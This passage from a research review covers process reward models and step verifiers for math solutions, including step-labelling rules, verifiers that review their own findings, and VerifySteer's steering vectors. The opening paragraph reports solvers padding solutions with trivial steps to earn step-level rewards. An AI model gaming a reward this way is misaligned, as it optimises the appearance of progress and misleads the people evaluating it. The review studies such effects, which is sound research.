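Rewarding individual steps also led solvers to split their work into trivial steps. One problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. In one version of the training, solutions kept growing and the verifier marked few of their steps as wrong. A long run of "correct" verdicts may have made the verifier more likely to give another, but the added steps may also have been mostly true.

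### A separate scorer for solutions that recover

Yang and colleagues trained a process reward model with 7 billion parameters on 1.7 million samples, labelled under their rules for self-correcting solutions. It scores each step separately, without taking its own verdicts as input. On the steps of 800 test solutions, they report an F1 of 0.828, compared with 0.768 for the best existing model. The existing model recognised 97.2% of the correct steps, but only 63.4% of the steps it accepted were correct. The corresponding figures for the new model were 80.6% and 85.0%.

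To see whether labels after the first error help, the researchers trained on the same solutions without them. They then used each verifier to pick the best of 64 solutions:

| Training labels | MATH problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All steps | 79.2% | 23.3% |
| Up to the first error | 78.0% | 20.0% |
| Up to the first error, with extra solutions | 79.2% | 16.7% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the differences in scores on it amount to one or two problems. On the MATH problems, extra solutions made up for the missing labels, which suggests that the later labels mainly reduce the amount of data needed. The test measures how well a verifier picks whole solutions, not how well it labels the steps after an error.

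A separate scorer can still learn from labels in which one error has led to others. In *SPARE*, by Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, a model compares a solution with a reference solution and labels all the steps of the first in one text. A separate scorer is then trained on those labels. If a wrong label for step 2 led the model to mislabel step 3, the scorer would learn from both mistakes.

### Verifiers that review their findings

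In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B to check a solution in stages. The model plans its checks, carries them out one at a time, and reviews its findings before giving a verdict on the whole solution. It can run short Python programs for calculations.

The prompt tells the model to compare each step with "all previously verified steps", so one wrong acceptance can support another. The final review can correct this, because the prompt instructs the model to answer "false" if the review reveals a new inconsistency. The prompt has no similar instruction for withdrawing a mistaken objection, and the model may stop checking once it finds a clear error. This design therefore seems better suited to catching missed errors than to removing false alarms. By contrast, the rereading judges in Temporal Consistency mostly withdrew objections.

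A second pass works backwards from the conclusion, and the program averages the scores from both directions. When the verifier picked one of 128 solutions to each MATH problem, accuracy rose from 72.4% with the original Qwen3 4B to 77.4% without Python and 79.0% with it. The full procedure used 8,349 tokens per solution, while the original model used 2,560. Each direction also did well alone, using about half as many tokens as the full procedure.

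Zhang and colleagues tested the effects of the two directions, the Python tool and the training stages, but not of the review itself. They also didn't hide the earlier findings from the model. Their training excludes the output of Python programs from the loss, but the model can still read that output.

Rahman and colleagues don't report hiding earlier verdicts either, and neither paper compares true labels with the verifier's own, as the control runs proposed above would.

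Exact tools may limit the spread of errors in some cases. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a verifier that checks the key claims in order and sends exact calculations to software. The software returns 13 for 16 − 3 regardless of the verifier's verdict on step 1. But it can't determine whether an argument is justified, so earlier verdicts could still influence that judgement.

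### A leaning that precedes the written check

A verifier's explanation may not have produced its verdict. Zhou and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 8B often accepted a faulty step after only repeating it. In a problem about bandages, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the model accepted the step without redoing the arithmetic.

Qwen usually writes one paragraph about each step, with a blank line between paragraphs. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the model's tendency to accept or reject a step was already present at the blank line before the paragraph about that step. To test this, they looked at the model's hidden state at that blank line. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for each piece of text at each layer.

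They took 500 flawed solutions from the automatically labelled collection in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) and had the model check each one 16 times. They kept only the solutions for which at least one check found the right first error and at least one accepted everything. They then compared the hidden states just before the paragraph about the faulty step:

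```
strictness vector d = average state before correct rejections
                    - average state before false acceptances
```

They built a leniency vector the same way from 500 flawless solutions, subtracting the average state before false rejections from the average state before correct acceptances.

To steer the model, a program adds a multiple of one of these vectors to the hidden state h at every blank line, then rescales the result to its original length:

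```
new h = |h| x (h + a x d) / |h + a x d|
```

The number a controls the strength. If h were (3, 4) and a × d were (2, 0), the sum would be (5, 4). Rescaling the sum to h's length of 5 would give about (3.9, 3.1), which points in a different direction from h.

On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, Qwen3 8B accepted up to 33.3% fewer flawed solutions with the strictness vector and rejected up to 56.5% fewer sound ones with the leniency vector. The effect varied smoothly with the vector's strength and was greatest around layer 22 of 36. Both percentages are the best results from a search over layers and strengths on the same test problems, so they probably overstate the effect on new problems.

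The steered model also wrote different explanations. On the bandage problem, it redid the sum and got x + 59. Evidently it could already find the error, so some missed errors may come from a tendency to accept rather than a lack of skill. However, the vector comes only from errors that the model caught at least once in 16 attempts, so steering may do little for errors it never catches.

#### Choosing when to be strict

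Applying the strictness vector everywhere also made the model reject more correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to predict from the prompt's hidden states whether a solution is correct. Their method, VerifySteer, uses this prediction to choose whether to steer toward strictness, toward leniency or not at all. It steers only at blank lines where the hidden state doesn't already point in the chosen direction. The table gives the first-error F1.

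| Judge | Test set | Single check | Vote | VerifySteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | ProcessBench | 25.1 | 26.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | ProcessBench | 69.9 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | Hard2Verify | 29.1 | 31.2 | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B | Hard2Verify | 41.5 | 42.7 | 51.1 |

The vote used four checks on ProcessBench and eight on Hard2Verify. FARE-20B is a verifier trained on 2.5 million samples, so extensive training evidently doesn't remove the leaning.

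Part of the gain may come from the classifier, which learned from thousands of labelled solutions. Steering every solution towards strictness located about as many first errors on ProcessBench as a version of VerifySteer that used only the strictness vector, but it passed far fewer sound solutions. The study doesn't compare the vectors with random ones of the same size, which would show how much any disturbance at the blank lines changes the verdicts. However, the two vectors have opposite effects, so a purely random disturbance is an unlikely explanation.

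#### Whether earlier verdicts cause the leaning

The hidden state before a paragraph can reflect everything the model has read and written so far, including its earlier verdicts. Zhou and colleagues didn't design the study to separate these influences, but the way they built the strictness vector helps narrow them down.

Suppose the first error is in step 6. Checks that correctly identify it and checks that accept the whole solution have normally both accepted steps 1 to 5. Their verdicts are therefore the same up to the blank line before step 6, so verdicts can't explain why their hidden states differ there. For any one solution, the checks differ at that point only in the wording of their earlier paragraphs. The groups' average hidden states may also differ because some solutions contribute more checks to one group than to the other.

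Five "correct" verdicts in a row could still make the model more likely to accept step 6. Both groups would share this effect, so subtracting one average from the other would largely cancel it. The study therefore doesn't establish whether earlier verdicts contribute to the leaning. The classifier shows that some useful information about the solution's correctness is present before the model writes its first verdict.

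Labels in a prompt can affect a judge even when it reasons before answering. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 marketing messages. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 with step-by-step reasoning corrected 36.9% of them when it didn't see the classifier's label and 22.5% when the prompt included it. However, that label was for the message being judged rather than an earlier one, and the prompts also differed in other ways.

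To test for carry-over between steps, an experimenter could change one earlier verdict and measure the next hidden state along the strictness vector:

```
leaning = (h · d) / |d|
```

If a false "incorrect" beside step 2 raised this number before step 3 and made the model more likely to reject that step, the experimenter could steer the state back to its original value. If the model then accepted step 3 again, the wrong label probably spread through the leaning. If it still rejected the step, the label must also have acted by another route.
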